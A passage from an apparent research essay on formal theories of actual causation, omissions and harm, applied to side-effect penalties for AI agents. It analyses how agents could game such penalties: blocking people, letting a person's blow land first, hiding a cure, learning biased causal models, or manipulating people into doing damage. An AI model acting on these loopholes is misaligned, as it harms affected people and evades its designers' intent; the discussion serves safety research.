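Suzy's throw is a cause because the outcome depends on it if we imagine that Billy doesn't throw. To test Billy's throw the same way, we imagine that Suzy doesn't throw. But AC2(b) requires that the bottle still shatter when "Billy hits" is set back to its actual value of 0. It doesn't, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

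### The 2015 modification

In 2015 Halpern replaced AC2(a) with a stricter condition. It is met if the outcome no longer occurs when we give X some other value and hold any other variables we choose at their actual values. We may not give a new value to anything except X. AC2(b) follows from this condition, so it no longer has to be stated separately.

To test whether Suzy's throw is a cause, we hold "Billy hits" at 0 and remove her throw. Nothing then hits the bottle, so it doesn't shatter, and her throw is a cause. No similar test makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle, which shatters whatever he does. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, describe Suzy's throw as a but-for cause conditional on Billy's rock not hitting.

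The modified test is easier to apply to an agent in one respect than a baseline, which requires a forecast of what the person would have done. When a robot and a person both swing at a vase and the robot's arm hits it first, the modified test holds fixed the recorded fact that the person's arm did not hit the vase. The trainer needs to know how vases break and who hit this one, but not what would have happened half a second later.

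The modified definition differs from the earlier versions on the forest fire. When we test the lightning alone, we can't imagine the match away, because it did fall, and the lit match would burn the forest even without lightning. The forest survives only if we change both, so the cause is the lightning and the match together, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, each is a cause by itself.

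A designer who uses the modified definition has to penalize the agent for being part of a cause. Otherwise, when an agent and a person smash a vase together, once again neither is held responsible. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier versions, so penalizing parts of causes never covers more cases than penalizing causes under either earlier version.

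### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The main alternative in legal theory is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The legal scholar Richard Wright developed it from work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An event is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome. Lightning alone was enough to start the forest fire, so it is a cause even though the match was also enough. The match is a cause for the same reason. If the fire had needed both, each would be a cause because each would be a necessary element of the same sufficient set.

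Halpern objects that the test doesn't define "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright answers that Pamela must also have been alive when the poison took effect. But Halpern points out that she dies whether or not this condition holds, so adding it doesn't make the other conditions any more sufficient.

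Beckers defines causation by treating the equations of a causal model as causal laws. A set of events is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's equation gives that result whatever values the remaining variables take. An event directly causes an outcome if adding it to some insufficient set of actual events makes that set sufficient. It also causes anything it leads to through a chain of direct causes. When the model includes variables for hits, such a chain runs from Suzy's throw to the broken bottle, but none runs from Billy's throw.

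These chains would cause a serious problem for a penalty. Suppose Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy's rock shatters the bottle. His rock could hit an intact bottle only because hers had not hit it first. Her restraint therefore led to the hit that broke the bottle, so the plain NESS test counts it as a cause, which Beckers calls unacceptable. A penalty based on this test would penalize a robot in Suzy's place as much for keeping its arm still as for smashing the vase, and the robot could avoid the penalty only by stopping the person. The starting-state penalty also gives the robot an incentive to stop the person.

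Beckers's solution, the counterfactual NESS test, also compares the routes to an outcome. An event is a cause only if some alternative to it would not have produced the outcome by the same route or by part of it. Suzy's throw meets this condition because, without it, the damage would have needed the extra step of Billy's hit. If she instead holds back, her restraint fails the condition because throwing would have shattered the bottle by a shorter version of the same route.

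How to formalize NESS is disputed. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) offers a definition in the spirit of NESS and gives conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition. Beckers denies that Halpern's definition is a version of NESS. If the trainee loses his nerve and the supervisor shoots, the supervisor's shot is not a cause of death under Halpern's definition, even though the victim would have lived without that shot.

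The following table gives the causes in each case, assuming that the model for the last row has variables for who hit the vase.

| Case | But-for test | Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Halpern, 2015 | NESS, as Beckers defines it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vase needs two pushes | Each push | Each push | Each push | Each push |
| Two knocks at once, either enough | Neither | Each knock | Only the pair | Each knock |
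| The robot acts, so the person doesn't need to | None | The robot | The robot | The robot |
| Both swing, and the robot lands first | None | The robot | The robot | The robot |

### Bringing a loss forward

Most things that break would have broken eventually from another cause. A trainer who applies the but-for test only at the end, asking whether the thing would have been broken by then anyway, would therefore excuse almost everyone. Comparing the worlds with and without the agent's action at every step helps avoid this.

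The discounted forecasts proposed by Krakovna and colleagues turn this into a graded charge. If the vase would have lasted k more steps, and again counts as 1 while it is intact, the forecast without the robot's action has the value

(1 − γ) × (1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1)) = 1 − γ^k

Once the robot has broken the vase, the forecast is worth 0, so breaking it k steps early costs 1 − γ^k. With γ at 0.99, the charges are:

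| Steps the vase had left | Charge for breaking it now |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.634 |
| It would never have broken | 1 |

The amounts depend heavily on the discount factor. At 0.9, breaking the vase ten steps early costs 0.65.

The actual-cause penalty is 1 in every row. Suppose β is 1 and walking through the vase saves the robot time worth 0.05. Under the graded penalty, the robot walks through any vase that would last at most five more steps and goes around the others. Under the actual-cause penalty, it always goes around. The graded penalty is closer to what people lose, which is a few more steps with the vase, but its accuracy depends on the forecast. If the person would have changed their mind, the robot destroys a vase that would have survived and receives only a small penalty.

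The robot can't reduce the graded charge by making the person act sooner. Suppose it moves the person's blow from 100 steps away to 10 steps away, then breaks the vase itself. If we ignore the time this takes, the charge is 0.538 for moving the blow and 0.096 for breaking the vase. The total is 0.634, the same as for breaking the vase at the outset.

Attaching a time to the outcome can also penalize a rescue. Suppose a robot catches a falling vase at three o'clock and a person breaks it at four. Without the rescue, the vase would have broken at three instead, so the robot is a but-for cause of "the vase broke at four". A truncated graded charge avoids this, because the vase lasted longer with the robot than it would have without it.

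### How the choice of variables changes the answer

A small change to the causal model can shift the whole attribution of an outcome from one party to another. Halpern takes the example of a fire that either lightning or a match would have started, and adds a variable for "match without lightning". The fire now starts if lightning strikes or if the new variable is 1. This model makes the same prediction as the old one for every combination of lightning and match. But the new variable was actually 0, and when it is held at 0, the fire depends only on the lightning. Under all three versions of the definition, the lightning is now the only cause, and the match isn't part of one.

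Halpern considers this a merit, because a modeller who includes the variable shows that they care whether the fire was due to lightning. In a penalty, however, it is a loophole. If the model contains a variable for "the robot knocked the vase and the person didn't", the person alone is blamed whenever both knock the vase and it breaks. Experiments that vary only the two knocks would not expose the bias. An agent that learns its own causal model would gain by learning this one.

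The answer can also depend on what other people could have done. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) gives an example in which Julie gives Bob a full lethal dose of poison and Jane gives him half a dose. If Julie could have given nothing, she alone caused his death under the 2015 definition, because withholding her dose would have saved him. If her only alternative was to give half a dose, Bob would still have received a full dose in total, so Jane becomes part of the cause even though both women acted the same way as before.

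Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on options that Julie didn't take, and argues that we should treat a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was. A designer who penalizes a robot for its half of a joint harm faces the same difficulty, since the penalty can depend on which options the person has in the model.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2012), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, hold that once someone has chosen the variables, there is a correct set of equations, which experiments could in principle test. But even five yes-or-no variables allow 2^80 sets of equations, or more than 10^24. Models become manageable when each variable depends directly on only a few others.

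### Which penalties reward stopping the person

The following calculations apply these tests to an agent's choices and are not from the papers. Suppose a person is about to knock the vase, and the agent can leave it alone, knock it at the same moment, or block the person. Both the Halpern–Pearl definition and the usual formal version of the but-for test require only that *some* other action would have changed the outcome, so what they attribute to the agent depends on which alternatives the designer allows.

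| What the agent does | But-for, compared with leaving it alone | Actual cause, compared with leaving it alone | Either test, compared with any option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Knocks it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blocks the person | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If blocking counts as an alternative, standing aside becomes a cause of the break, and the agent is penalized as it would be under the starting-state penalty. In later work, Halpern decides whether such an omission should count partly by ranking situations by how normal they are. If the only permitted alternative is leaving the vase alone, neither the but-for penalty nor the actual-cause penalty rewards blocking. Unlike the actual-cause penalty, the but-for penalty lets the agent join in any harm that was coming anyway.

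The gap in the but-for penalty grows when there are several agents. Suppose two robots can each save time by walking through the same vase. If only one goes, it gets the full penalty. If both go, neither is penalized, because the vase would still have broken if either one had stayed back. A robot that expects the other to go can therefore go too without penalty, so two robots each trained to avoid but-for harm could learn to do their damage together. An actual-cause penalty that includes parts of causes would penalize both.

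Limiting the alternatives doesn't remove every reason to interfere. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, and the fish die. Suppose an agent runs the plant that dumps 100 kilograms, and its task requires the discharge. The table shows the agent's penalty if the tests apply only to that discharge.

| Amount that kills the fish | But-for charge if the other company dumps | But-for charge if the agent stops it | Actual-cause charge if the other company dumps | Actual-cause charge if the agent stops it |
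|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 80 kg | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 kg | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies are causes under every definition. The agent can avoid either penalty by stopping the other company or by cutting its own discharge below 60 kilograms, and it will choose whichever reduces its reward less. The inaction baseline creates the same incentive here, because the fish would have lived if the agent had done nothing. The proof that an inaction baseline removes the interference incentive doesn't apply, since it covers only an agent with no task. People might welcome the agent warning the other company, but they probably wouldn't want it to block the company's outlet pipe.

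With a threshold of 50 kilograms, the but-for penalty creates the opposite incentive. The agent is not penalized as long as the other company dumps enough to kill the fish by itself, so it has a reason to persuade that company not to clean up. Removing all the agent's actions from the comparison, including the persuasion, fixes this problem. The actual-cause penalty doesn't have the problem, because the agent is penalized for its own discharge whatever the other company does.

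An actual-cause penalty rewards an agent for acting second. If a robot and a person are both about to hit a vase, the robot can slow down slightly and let the person's blow land first. The robot then gets no penalty, just as Billy's throw is not a cause because it lands second. This does little harm if the person was going to break the vase anyway.

### Whether there is one correct definition

Halpern wrote in 2015 that he knew of no convincing way to show that a definition is right, and that the most anyone can do is show that it is useful. He also thinks the choice of model should depend on what people want to learn. In his example, a drunk 18-year-old dies in a car crash. A road engineer may blame a sharp bend, while a politician may blame the law that let him drink, and each draws a different lesson.

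Others still aim for a single answer. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) starts from the idea of ignoring the backup process, so that Suzy's throw makes a difference once Billy's is removed from the model. It claims that actual causation consists of exactly the but-for relations found in such simplified models.

Halpern and Pass generalize Halpern's 2015 definition of causation so that it doesn't require a structural causal model. On their account, A caused B if there is some true statement C such that B would have been false if C had been true and A false. The choice of language determines which statements can serve as C. If the language contains only statements about the values of a causal model's variables, the result agrees with the 2015 definition. A richer language also covers causes that involve beliefs or "either–or" statements.

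*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) instead repairs the but-for test. It replaces the actual cause, and every action that the cause preempted, with an action that does nothing, and checks whether the effect still follows. Suppose a robot breaks a vase at noon that a person would otherwise have broken at three. With both actions replaced, the vase stays intact. The test can only confirm a cause we have already identified, because we must know which actions that cause preempted.

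A designer who has settled on a definition of causation may still be unable to compute it. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large model. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) sample from the sets of variables that could be held fixed, rather than searching all of them, and average the results into a graded score. They prove that, under stated conditions, the exact score is positive if and only if the event is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. The method still needs a causal model, and sampling can miss a rare set of variables that would reveal the cause.

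A designer can compare these definitions by working out what an agent would do under each, without deciding which is correct. For example, the plain NESS test, whatever its merits in court, is unsuitable for a penalty because a robot would be penalized for leaving a vase alone.

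## Whether letting something happen counts as causing it

A robot that stands by while a customer eats a dish of sushi does nothing to the dish, but its failure to act still passes the but-for test, because the customer would not have eaten the sushi if the robot had taken it. A penalty that covers such failures is as large as the starting-state penalty, and the robot can avoid it in the same way, by taking the dish.

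Comparing the robot only with one that leaves the dish alone removes this charge, but the same comparison gives the wrong answer for an agent whose job is to step in. Suppose a hospital has an agent watch a patient monitor and call a nurse if the patient's heart rate drops. One night the heart rate drops, the agent doesn't call, and the patient dies. Because the agent did nothing, comparing its behavior with doing nothing implies that it made no difference.

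The two cases have the same causal structure. Let T = 1 if something threatens a loss (a hungry customer or a failing heart), I = 1 if the agent intervenes, and L = 1 if the loss occurs. In both cases

L = T × (1 − I)

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) use the same equation for a neighbour who doesn't water a homeowner's flowers in hot weather. A test that relies only on the equations must give the same answer wherever the equations match, even where people judge the cases differently. They call this the "problem of isomorphism".

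Philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. Isaac Asimov's fictional "zeroth law" forbids robots to harm humanity or let it come to harm through inaction. Richens, Beard and Thompson point out in *Counterfactual harm* that the second part is ambiguous, because it could mean causing harm by inaction or merely failing to help.

### Responsibility as the power to prevent

Some formal work does not distinguish between causing an outcome and letting it happen. It starts from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated this principle in 1969 in order to attack it. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) take "could have done otherwise" to mean that at some point in the process the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever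 anyone else did. Under this definition, if a president orders a nuclear launch and two officers turn their keys, all three are responsible because any one of them could have stopped it.

For the sushi dish, the definition works backwards from the end of a run:

1. Mark every ending in which the dish is still uneaten.
2. Mark every earlier point at which the robot has an action that leads only to marked points, whatever the customer does.
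3. Repeat until no new points qualify.
4. If the customer eats the dish, the robot is responsible if the run passed through a marked point.

A robot that starts at a marked point, where it can take the dish, is responsible for the meal even if it walks away, because it could have stayed. A robot that can reach twenty tables is responsible for the meals at all twenty.

The definition also excuses too much. Suppose an agent and a person act at the same moment, and the person goes for a vase. A penalty of 1 for each loss the agent is responsible for gives these charges:

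| What the agent does | Charge if it is able to block the person | Charge if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase alone | 1 | 0 |
| Knocks the vase | 1 | 0 |
| Blocks the person | 0 | – |

The middle column matches the starting-state penalty exactly. In the last column, the agent gets no penalty for smashing the vase, because it could not guarantee that the vase would survive. This holds even if the person keeps still, since the person might have acted. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes the same gap with two factories that each hold 20 kilograms of pollutant, enough to kill the fish in a river. If the factories decide at the same time, neither is responsible for the dead fish, even when only one of them dumps its pollutant.

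Responsibility under this definition also doesn't depend on who was following the rules. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe a real accident in which a driver braked at a yellow light and a lorry ran into the back of his car. By their definition, the driver was responsible because driving on would have guaranteed no collision, while the lorry driver was not responsible because the lorry was too heavy to stop in time.

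When an outcome depends partly on chance, responsibility can come in degrees, and the degree also rises with ability. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two driverless cars at a snowy junction, which crash unless at least one of them stops. When they brake, the first car fails to stop 20% of the time and the second 60%. Neither brakes, and they crash. The first car's degree of responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first had the better chance of stopping. If the first car had perfect brakes, the formula would give it 0.80 for the same behaviour.

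Mu and Najib compare what happened with the best the agents could have done. In another of their examples, a car turns left and is certain to arrive late, when turning right would have meant only a 20% chance of being late. Its responsibility can be at most 0.8. So this approach also has a default, which is the agent's best effort at prevention. For a restaurant robot, this in effect makes protecting uneaten sushi part of its job.

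Naumov and Tao discuss a further condition, that the agent must have known which strategy would work. Someone who draws the short straw could have drawn a long one, but didn't know which was which. A penalty that used this condition could reward ignorance, since the hospital agent might avoid responsibility by not looking at the monitor. Naumov and Tao limit this problem by arguing that an agent is still responsible if it knew earlier that it would later find out what to do.

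### The dispute over omissions

Beebee (2004), in *Causing and Nothingness*, denies that absences cause anything. In one of her examples, Flora regularly waters her neighbour's orchids as a favour. She stops, and the orchids die. Most people would say that Flora's omission caused their death. But if passing the but-for test is enough, everyone else who failed to water the orchids also caused it. By the same test, Beebee caused a woman in Mexico City to drink her coffee by not shooting her before she put the kettle on.

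One could add that an omission is a cause only if it is abnormal or breaks a moral, legal or other norm. Beebee accepts that this matches ordinary judgments well, but she objects that facts about causation would then depend on human rules and would often be indeterminate. For example, if Flora always stops doing a favour after a month, it is unclear whether it is normal or abnormal for her to stop watering on day thirty-one.

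One could instead count an omission as a cause only if the missing act could easily have happened. Beebee replies that people still hold a man's neglect responsible for his dog's blindness when they know he never looks after the dog. She also sees no sensible way to draw the line between acts that could easily have happened and acts that could not. She concludes that omissions can explain events without causing them. On her view, the orchids died because Flora stopped watering them, but Flora's omission was not a cause of their death.

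Beebee holds that omissions aren't causes, so on her view a penalty for causing a loss would apply to neither the restaurant robot nor the silent hospital agent. It would apply to both if omissions are causes, as David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer hold. To penalize only the hospital agent, a trainer has to know what each agent was supposed to do. A trainer who accepts Beebee's view could instead penalize omissions that explain a loss, but would still need to know each agent's duties to pick out the relevant ones.

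### Fixing the contrast at inaction

The simplest fix compares the agent's conduct only with doing nothing, so neither the restaurant robot nor the silent hospital agent is penalized. If the penalty uses absolute differences, the hospital agent is penalized even for calling the nurse, because the patient would have died if it had done nothing.

A designer can correct this through the task reward, by rewarding the hospital agent for each justified call. It is reasonable for the task reward to handle this, since watching the monitor is the agent's task. But the reward covers only the duties the designer has thought of, and a side-effect penalty is meant to cover what the designer leaves out.

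The inaction baseline already covers duties that arise from the agent's own earlier acts, so these need no separate list. For example, if an agent opens the front door and fails to close it, and the wind then breaks a vase, the baseline penalizes this apparent omission without any rule about closing doors.

A harder problem is that whether an agent counts as "doing nothing" can depend on an arbitrary design detail. Suppose the hospital rewires its system so that the agent sends an "all clear" signal every minute, and a missing signal summons the nurse. An inattentive agent that keeps sending the signal now causes the patient's death by acting, and receives the full penalty. Under the old wiring, the same inattention brought no penalty. Halpern and Hitchcock raise a similar doubt about whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath did something or merely didn't breathe.

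### Ranking situations by how normal they are

Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of possible worlds, by how normal they are, to the causal model. In the Halpern–Pearl definition, an event is a cause only if some imagined world shows that the outcome depended on it. Halpern and Hitchcock call this world a witness and require it to be at least as normal as the actual world. The ranking can be incomplete because some worlds may not be comparable.

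With the flowers, the witness for the neighbour's omission is a world in which the weather is hot, the neighbour waters the flowers and they live. The witness for the heat is a world with cool weather and no watering. Halpern and Hitchcock show that four philosophical positions on omissions correspond to different rankings:

| Position | How normal is the world in which the neighbour waters the flowers? | Status of the omission |
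|---|---|---|
| Beebee, Moore | Less normal than what happened | Not a cause |
| Dowe, Hall | At least as normal as what happened, but less normal than cool weather | A lesser cause than the heat |
| Lewis, Schaffer | About as normal as cool weather | As much a cause as the heat |
| McGrath | At least as normal as what happened, if the neighbour was supposed to water them | Depends on the duty |

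Under McGrath's version, the hospital agent's silence is a cause of the death, but the restaurant robot is not a cause of the meal. The hospital agent is compared with a world in which it calls the nurse, as it is supposed to. For the robot, the comparison is with a world in which it snatches a customer's lunch, which is less normal than standing by.

A trainer still has to decide what "normal" means, and Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately let the word cover both what usually happens and what ought to happen. If the trainer ranks worlds by frequency, an agent that often stays silent makes silence normal and so escapes the penalty. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a neighbour who agreed to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. They suspect people would see this neighbour as less of a cause, though perhaps no less to blame. A penalty that followed such judgments would reward repeated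 neglect, so the trainer has to rank worlds by the agent's duties rather than its habits.

We must also be able to apply those duties without already knowing who caused what. Halpern and Hitchcock note that a rule such as "don't cause problems" can't help, because we would need to know what caused the problem to tell whether someone had broken the rule. The same is true of "don't cause irreversible change", so we can't use the rule that motivates the penalty to produce the ranking.

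The ranking can also make one party's penalty depend on another's misconduct. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant take the last two pens from a receptionist's desk, leaving the receptionist with nothing to write with. Only assistants have permission to take pens. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the statement that the professor caused the problem 2.2 on average, and the same statement about the assistant −1.2. When both had permission, participants were more willing to call the assistant a cause, although the assistant had done the same thing. Halpern and Hitchcock reproduce this pattern by grading causes by how normal their witnesses are. If an agent's penalty used those grades, it would be smaller for the same damage when the other party was breaking a rule.

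The ranking is also hard to write down. Halpern and Hitchcock calculate that five yes-or-no variables allow 32 worlds, which can be strictly ranked in about 2.6 × 10^35 ways. They suggest deriving most of the ranking from the causal equations and listing only the exceptions, but the exceptions are what matter for an agent's duties.

*Absence and Abnormality* argues that abnormality is the wrong test of whether an absence is a cause, and gives mechanisms based on double prevention as counterexamples. In double prevention, one event removes something that was preventing the outcome. For example, an electromagnet holds a fire door open until an alarm cuts the current. The missing current seems to be a cause of the door's closing, even though the system is supposed to cut it.

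### Comparing with a default action or a default level of welfare

Accounts of harm add a measure of how well off people are. Richens and colleagues compare a person's actual welfare with what it would have been if the agent had taken a chosen default action:

harm = the expected value of max(0, U(outcome of the default action) − U(actual outcome))

Here U is the person's utility, a number for how much they value an outcome. The expectation is calculated given what actually happened. An agent that avoids harm maximizes U − λ × harm, where λ is the extra weight given to harm.

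In their golf club example, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of clubs he would have liked. She owes him nothing, so the default is not to give them, and the harm is 0. In a second version, Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs. The action and the outcome are the same, but the default is now to hand the clubs over, so keeping them causes a harm of 1 if having them is worth 1 to Bob.

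Another of their examples closely resembles the interference problem. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalizes variance treats every possible loss as its own doing, and if the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment and forgoes the $10. An assistant that penalizes harm heavily enough, measured against a default of leaving the investment alone, makes the trade, because Alice is better off whatever the market does.

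For the restaurant robot, the natural default is to leave things alone. Under that default, the robot causes no harm by letting the customer eat or by catching a falling vase, but it does cause harm by taking the customer's lunch. Neither truncated nor absolute differences in reachability could produce all three results. For the hospital agent, the designer can make calling the nurse the default, so that failing to call counts as harm. The drawback is that the designer has to supply people's utilities as well as the default action.

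Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that on Richens and colleagues' account an agent can never do harm by taking the default action. If a doctor follows the guidelines in giving a drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction to it, the doctor has harmed the patient, yet following the guidelines seems the obvious default. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison and needn't be the morally preferable action. To judge whether the drug did harm, one should compare it with no treatment. This answers the objection, but it means a single agent may need different defaults for different questions.

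Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility in place of a default action. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The person ends up below the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Strict harm" also requires that the alternative would not have led to something worse. Under a but-for test, an agent whose blow breaks a vase could excuse itself by pointing to a person whose blow was about to land. The second condition rules out this excuse because it uses Halpern's 2015 definition of actual cause. If both blows land together and either would have been enough, only the two blows as a pair meet the condition. The default utility depends on what the person can reasonably expect, so on this account a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States but not in a European country where nobody expects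 one.

A definition of harm based on a default utility can count a bystander's inaction as harm, even when the bystander has no duty to act. Suppose a person is about to break a stranger's vase, and a robot with no duty to guard it could block the person. The breakage counts as harm only if the default is that the owner keeps an intact vase. But with that default, the robot's failure to block the person also meets both conditions for harm. Richens and colleagues make this objection with another version of the golf clubs example. Alice keeps her clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and Eve robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Any default that makes the robbery harmful also makes Alice's decision harmful.

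The following table shows the result of applying each rule to four kinds of conduct. The normality ranking and the default action are assumed to reflect each agent's duties, and any harm counts as 1.

| Rule | Robot lets the customer eat | Robot takes the customer's dish | Hospital agent stays silent | Robot lets a person break a stranger's vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a strategy to prevent the loss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
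| Contrast fixed at inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normality ranking | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harm, with a default action | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harm, with a default utility | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The distinction between harm and strict harm also affects what an agent would do. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a driverless car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its passenger, Bob. His injuries would have been much worse if it had done nothing. Steering into the fence is a harm but not a strict harm, while doing nothing would have been both. A flat penalty for any harm would therefore give the driverless car no reason to prefer the fence, but a penalty for strict harm would. Bob says he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option, steering into the fence becomes a strict harm, so the verdict again depends on which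 alternatives are included.

### Whether facts alone can settle the default

In an online discussion of baselines, a reader asked Krakovna whether impact measures could distinguish killing someone through inaction from other effects of inaction. Krakovna replied that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. If nobody deploys the agent and someone dies, the death is not part of the agent's impact. Krakovna added that the word "killing" already implies responsibility, and that specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid.

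This position has some support in the literature on causation. Halpern and Hitchcock mention accounts that define a system's default behaviour as whatever it does when undisturbed, as a moving body in Newtonian mechanics continues at a constant speed. How a restaurant would run with an idle robot is a factual question, even if the answer is hard to predict.

But predicting what happens by default requires choosing a default, and the hospital case allows more than one. If the hospital had never installed the agent, it would probably have kept a nurse at the monitor, and the patient would have lived. Compared with that default, the agent is penalized for staying silent, without any mention of a duty. If we instead imagine the agent installed but idle, the patient dies by default and the agent is not penalized for silence. The reason to prefer the first default is that the hospital was relying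 on the agent, and that is a judgment about what the agent was there to do.

Halpern and Hitchcock make a similar distinction. They regard a causal model's equations as objective, but hold that judgments of actual causation also depend on norms. They don't regard the choice of norms as arbitrary, because a lawyer who says that a defendant caused some harm has to defend the norms behind that claim. Beckers and colleagues likewise say that reasonable people can disagree about the default. In their example, a doctor ends the life of a patient in great pain, and people who disagree about whether the doctor did harm may really disagree about what to compare the death with.

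Krakovna's position therefore holds for an agent like the restaurant robot, which has no duty to protect anything. Its designer can use inaction as the default without deciding whether the meal was a good thing. When an agent takes over work that other people depend on, its designer must also specify what that work requires. This judgment is narrower than assigning a utility to every outcome, but the designer can't get it from a causal model, because the same equation describes both agents.

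## Effects that pass through people's choices

An agent that breaks nothing and neglects no duty can still lead somebody else to do damage. In 2018, Turner considered an agent that pushes a vase to the left, where a person then decides to break it. The person could not have broken the vase in its old position, so the damage required both the push and the person's decision, and each passes the but-for test. A side-effect penalty must either count the loss against the agent or leave it out.

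Turner illustrated the difficulty with a small forest fire in California. A person might light it, deliberately persuade someone else to light it, incite someone without meaning to, set off a complicated chain of events that convinces someone to light it, or do something trivial that leads to a fire through a string of accidents. Turner's first impression was that people see some of these fires as outside their control because they can't predict the results of their actions. To someone who could foresee everything, all five cases would look alike, because in each one the fire starts if and only if they act.

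### Three rules for people's reactions

Turner treated people as players who make a choice each turn, and assumed that the agent can identify every player and predict perfectly what each would do. He then worked out what penalty to give the agent in three increasingly general situations.

If the agent makes only one choice, Turner uses the inaction baseline. Under that baseline, an agent whose humming annoys a person into smashing a vase is penalized for the broken vase.

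If the agent and the person both act repeatedly, this rule does not account for what Turner called the person's right to change their mind in response to the agent. The repaired rule is still based on an imagined case in which the agent is idle, but the person now behaves as if the agent had carried out its plan. The annoyed person smashes the vase in both the real and the imagined case, so the agent receives no penalty.

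The repair works only if earlier actions leave later options unchanged, and pushing the vase changes them. In the imagined world, the agent never moved the vase, so the person tries to break it and can't. The vase survives there, so the agent is still penalized for the person's decision.

For this general case, Turner compares one action at a time. An effect counts against the agent if it follows only when the agent takes its next action, and if the same effect actually happens at the same moment. Because of the second condition, an agent isn't penalized for pushing a vase off a table and catching it, since the vase would break only if the agent stopped halfway. The assessment of the push includes the vase's new position but not what the person decides later. By the time the person strikes, both of the cases being compared include the push, so the blow adds nothing to the agent's penalty.

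The table applies the rules to five kinds of conduct, counting each broken vase as 1 and ignoring everything else.

| What happens | Agent compared with doing nothing | Person reacts in both worlds | One action at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent annoys a person, who breaks a vase within reach | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent pushes a vase within reach, and a person breaks it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent pushes the vase within reach but locks the person out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
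| The agent breaks the vase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent talks a person into breaking a vase within reach | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To use the last column, the agent has to know which events are people's decisions. Krakovna suggested replacing the person with the whole environment, because things other than people can also react to an agent. She later added that a rule of this kind can miss delayed damage, and that an agent could exploit this by acting through chains of events that are hard to model.

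### The agent's choice between restraint and manipulation

Under the rule that compares the agent's behavior with doing nothing, locking the person out reduces the penalty from 1 to 0. Under the rule that takes one action at a time, an agent that wants the vase broken receives a penalty of 1 for breaking it and none for getting a person to break it. Turner described this as a trade-off. Penalizing an agent for people's reactions gives it a reason to prevent them from reacting, but if those reactions don't count, it can avoid the penalty by threatening or manipulating people into doing its damage.

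One of Turner's readers gave the example of an agent that has to find a cure for cancer with as few side effects as possible. If it tells anyone the cure, many people will recover, and their recovery counts as a side effect, so it keeps the cure secret. Turner agreed that this could happen. The problem arises only if the penalty counts gains as well as losses, but a truncated penalty, which counts only losses, would still give the agent a reason to hide anything people might use to do harm.

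Krakovna doubted that penalising an agent for people's reactions would lead it to immobilise them, since that is also a large effect. The penalty might instead discourage undue influence, which would be good. In the table, this means adding a penalty for locking the person out. If that penalty is above 1, locking the person out is no longer worthwhile, and the agent does best to leave the vase where it is. But relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent itself can do, and locking out only other people may hardly affect that. Turner did not know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset.

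Krakovna thought the real conflict might be between preventing manipulation and preventing offsetting. The stepwise inaction baseline prevents offsetting but can miss damage done through people, which the original inaction baseline catches.

Forecasts change the agent's incentives because they can include people's reactions. Krakovna distinguished between stopping those reactions after acting and avoiding actions that would provoke them. Suppose the agent pushes the vase and the forecast shows the person breaking it. As with the door left open on the way to the store, the agent incurs a penalty of 1 immediately, and locking the person out afterwards doesn't reduce it. Before it acts, however, the agent prefers actions that lead people to change less. Krakovna considered this desirable because an agent that talks somebody into breaking the vase also incurs a penalty under the same forecast.

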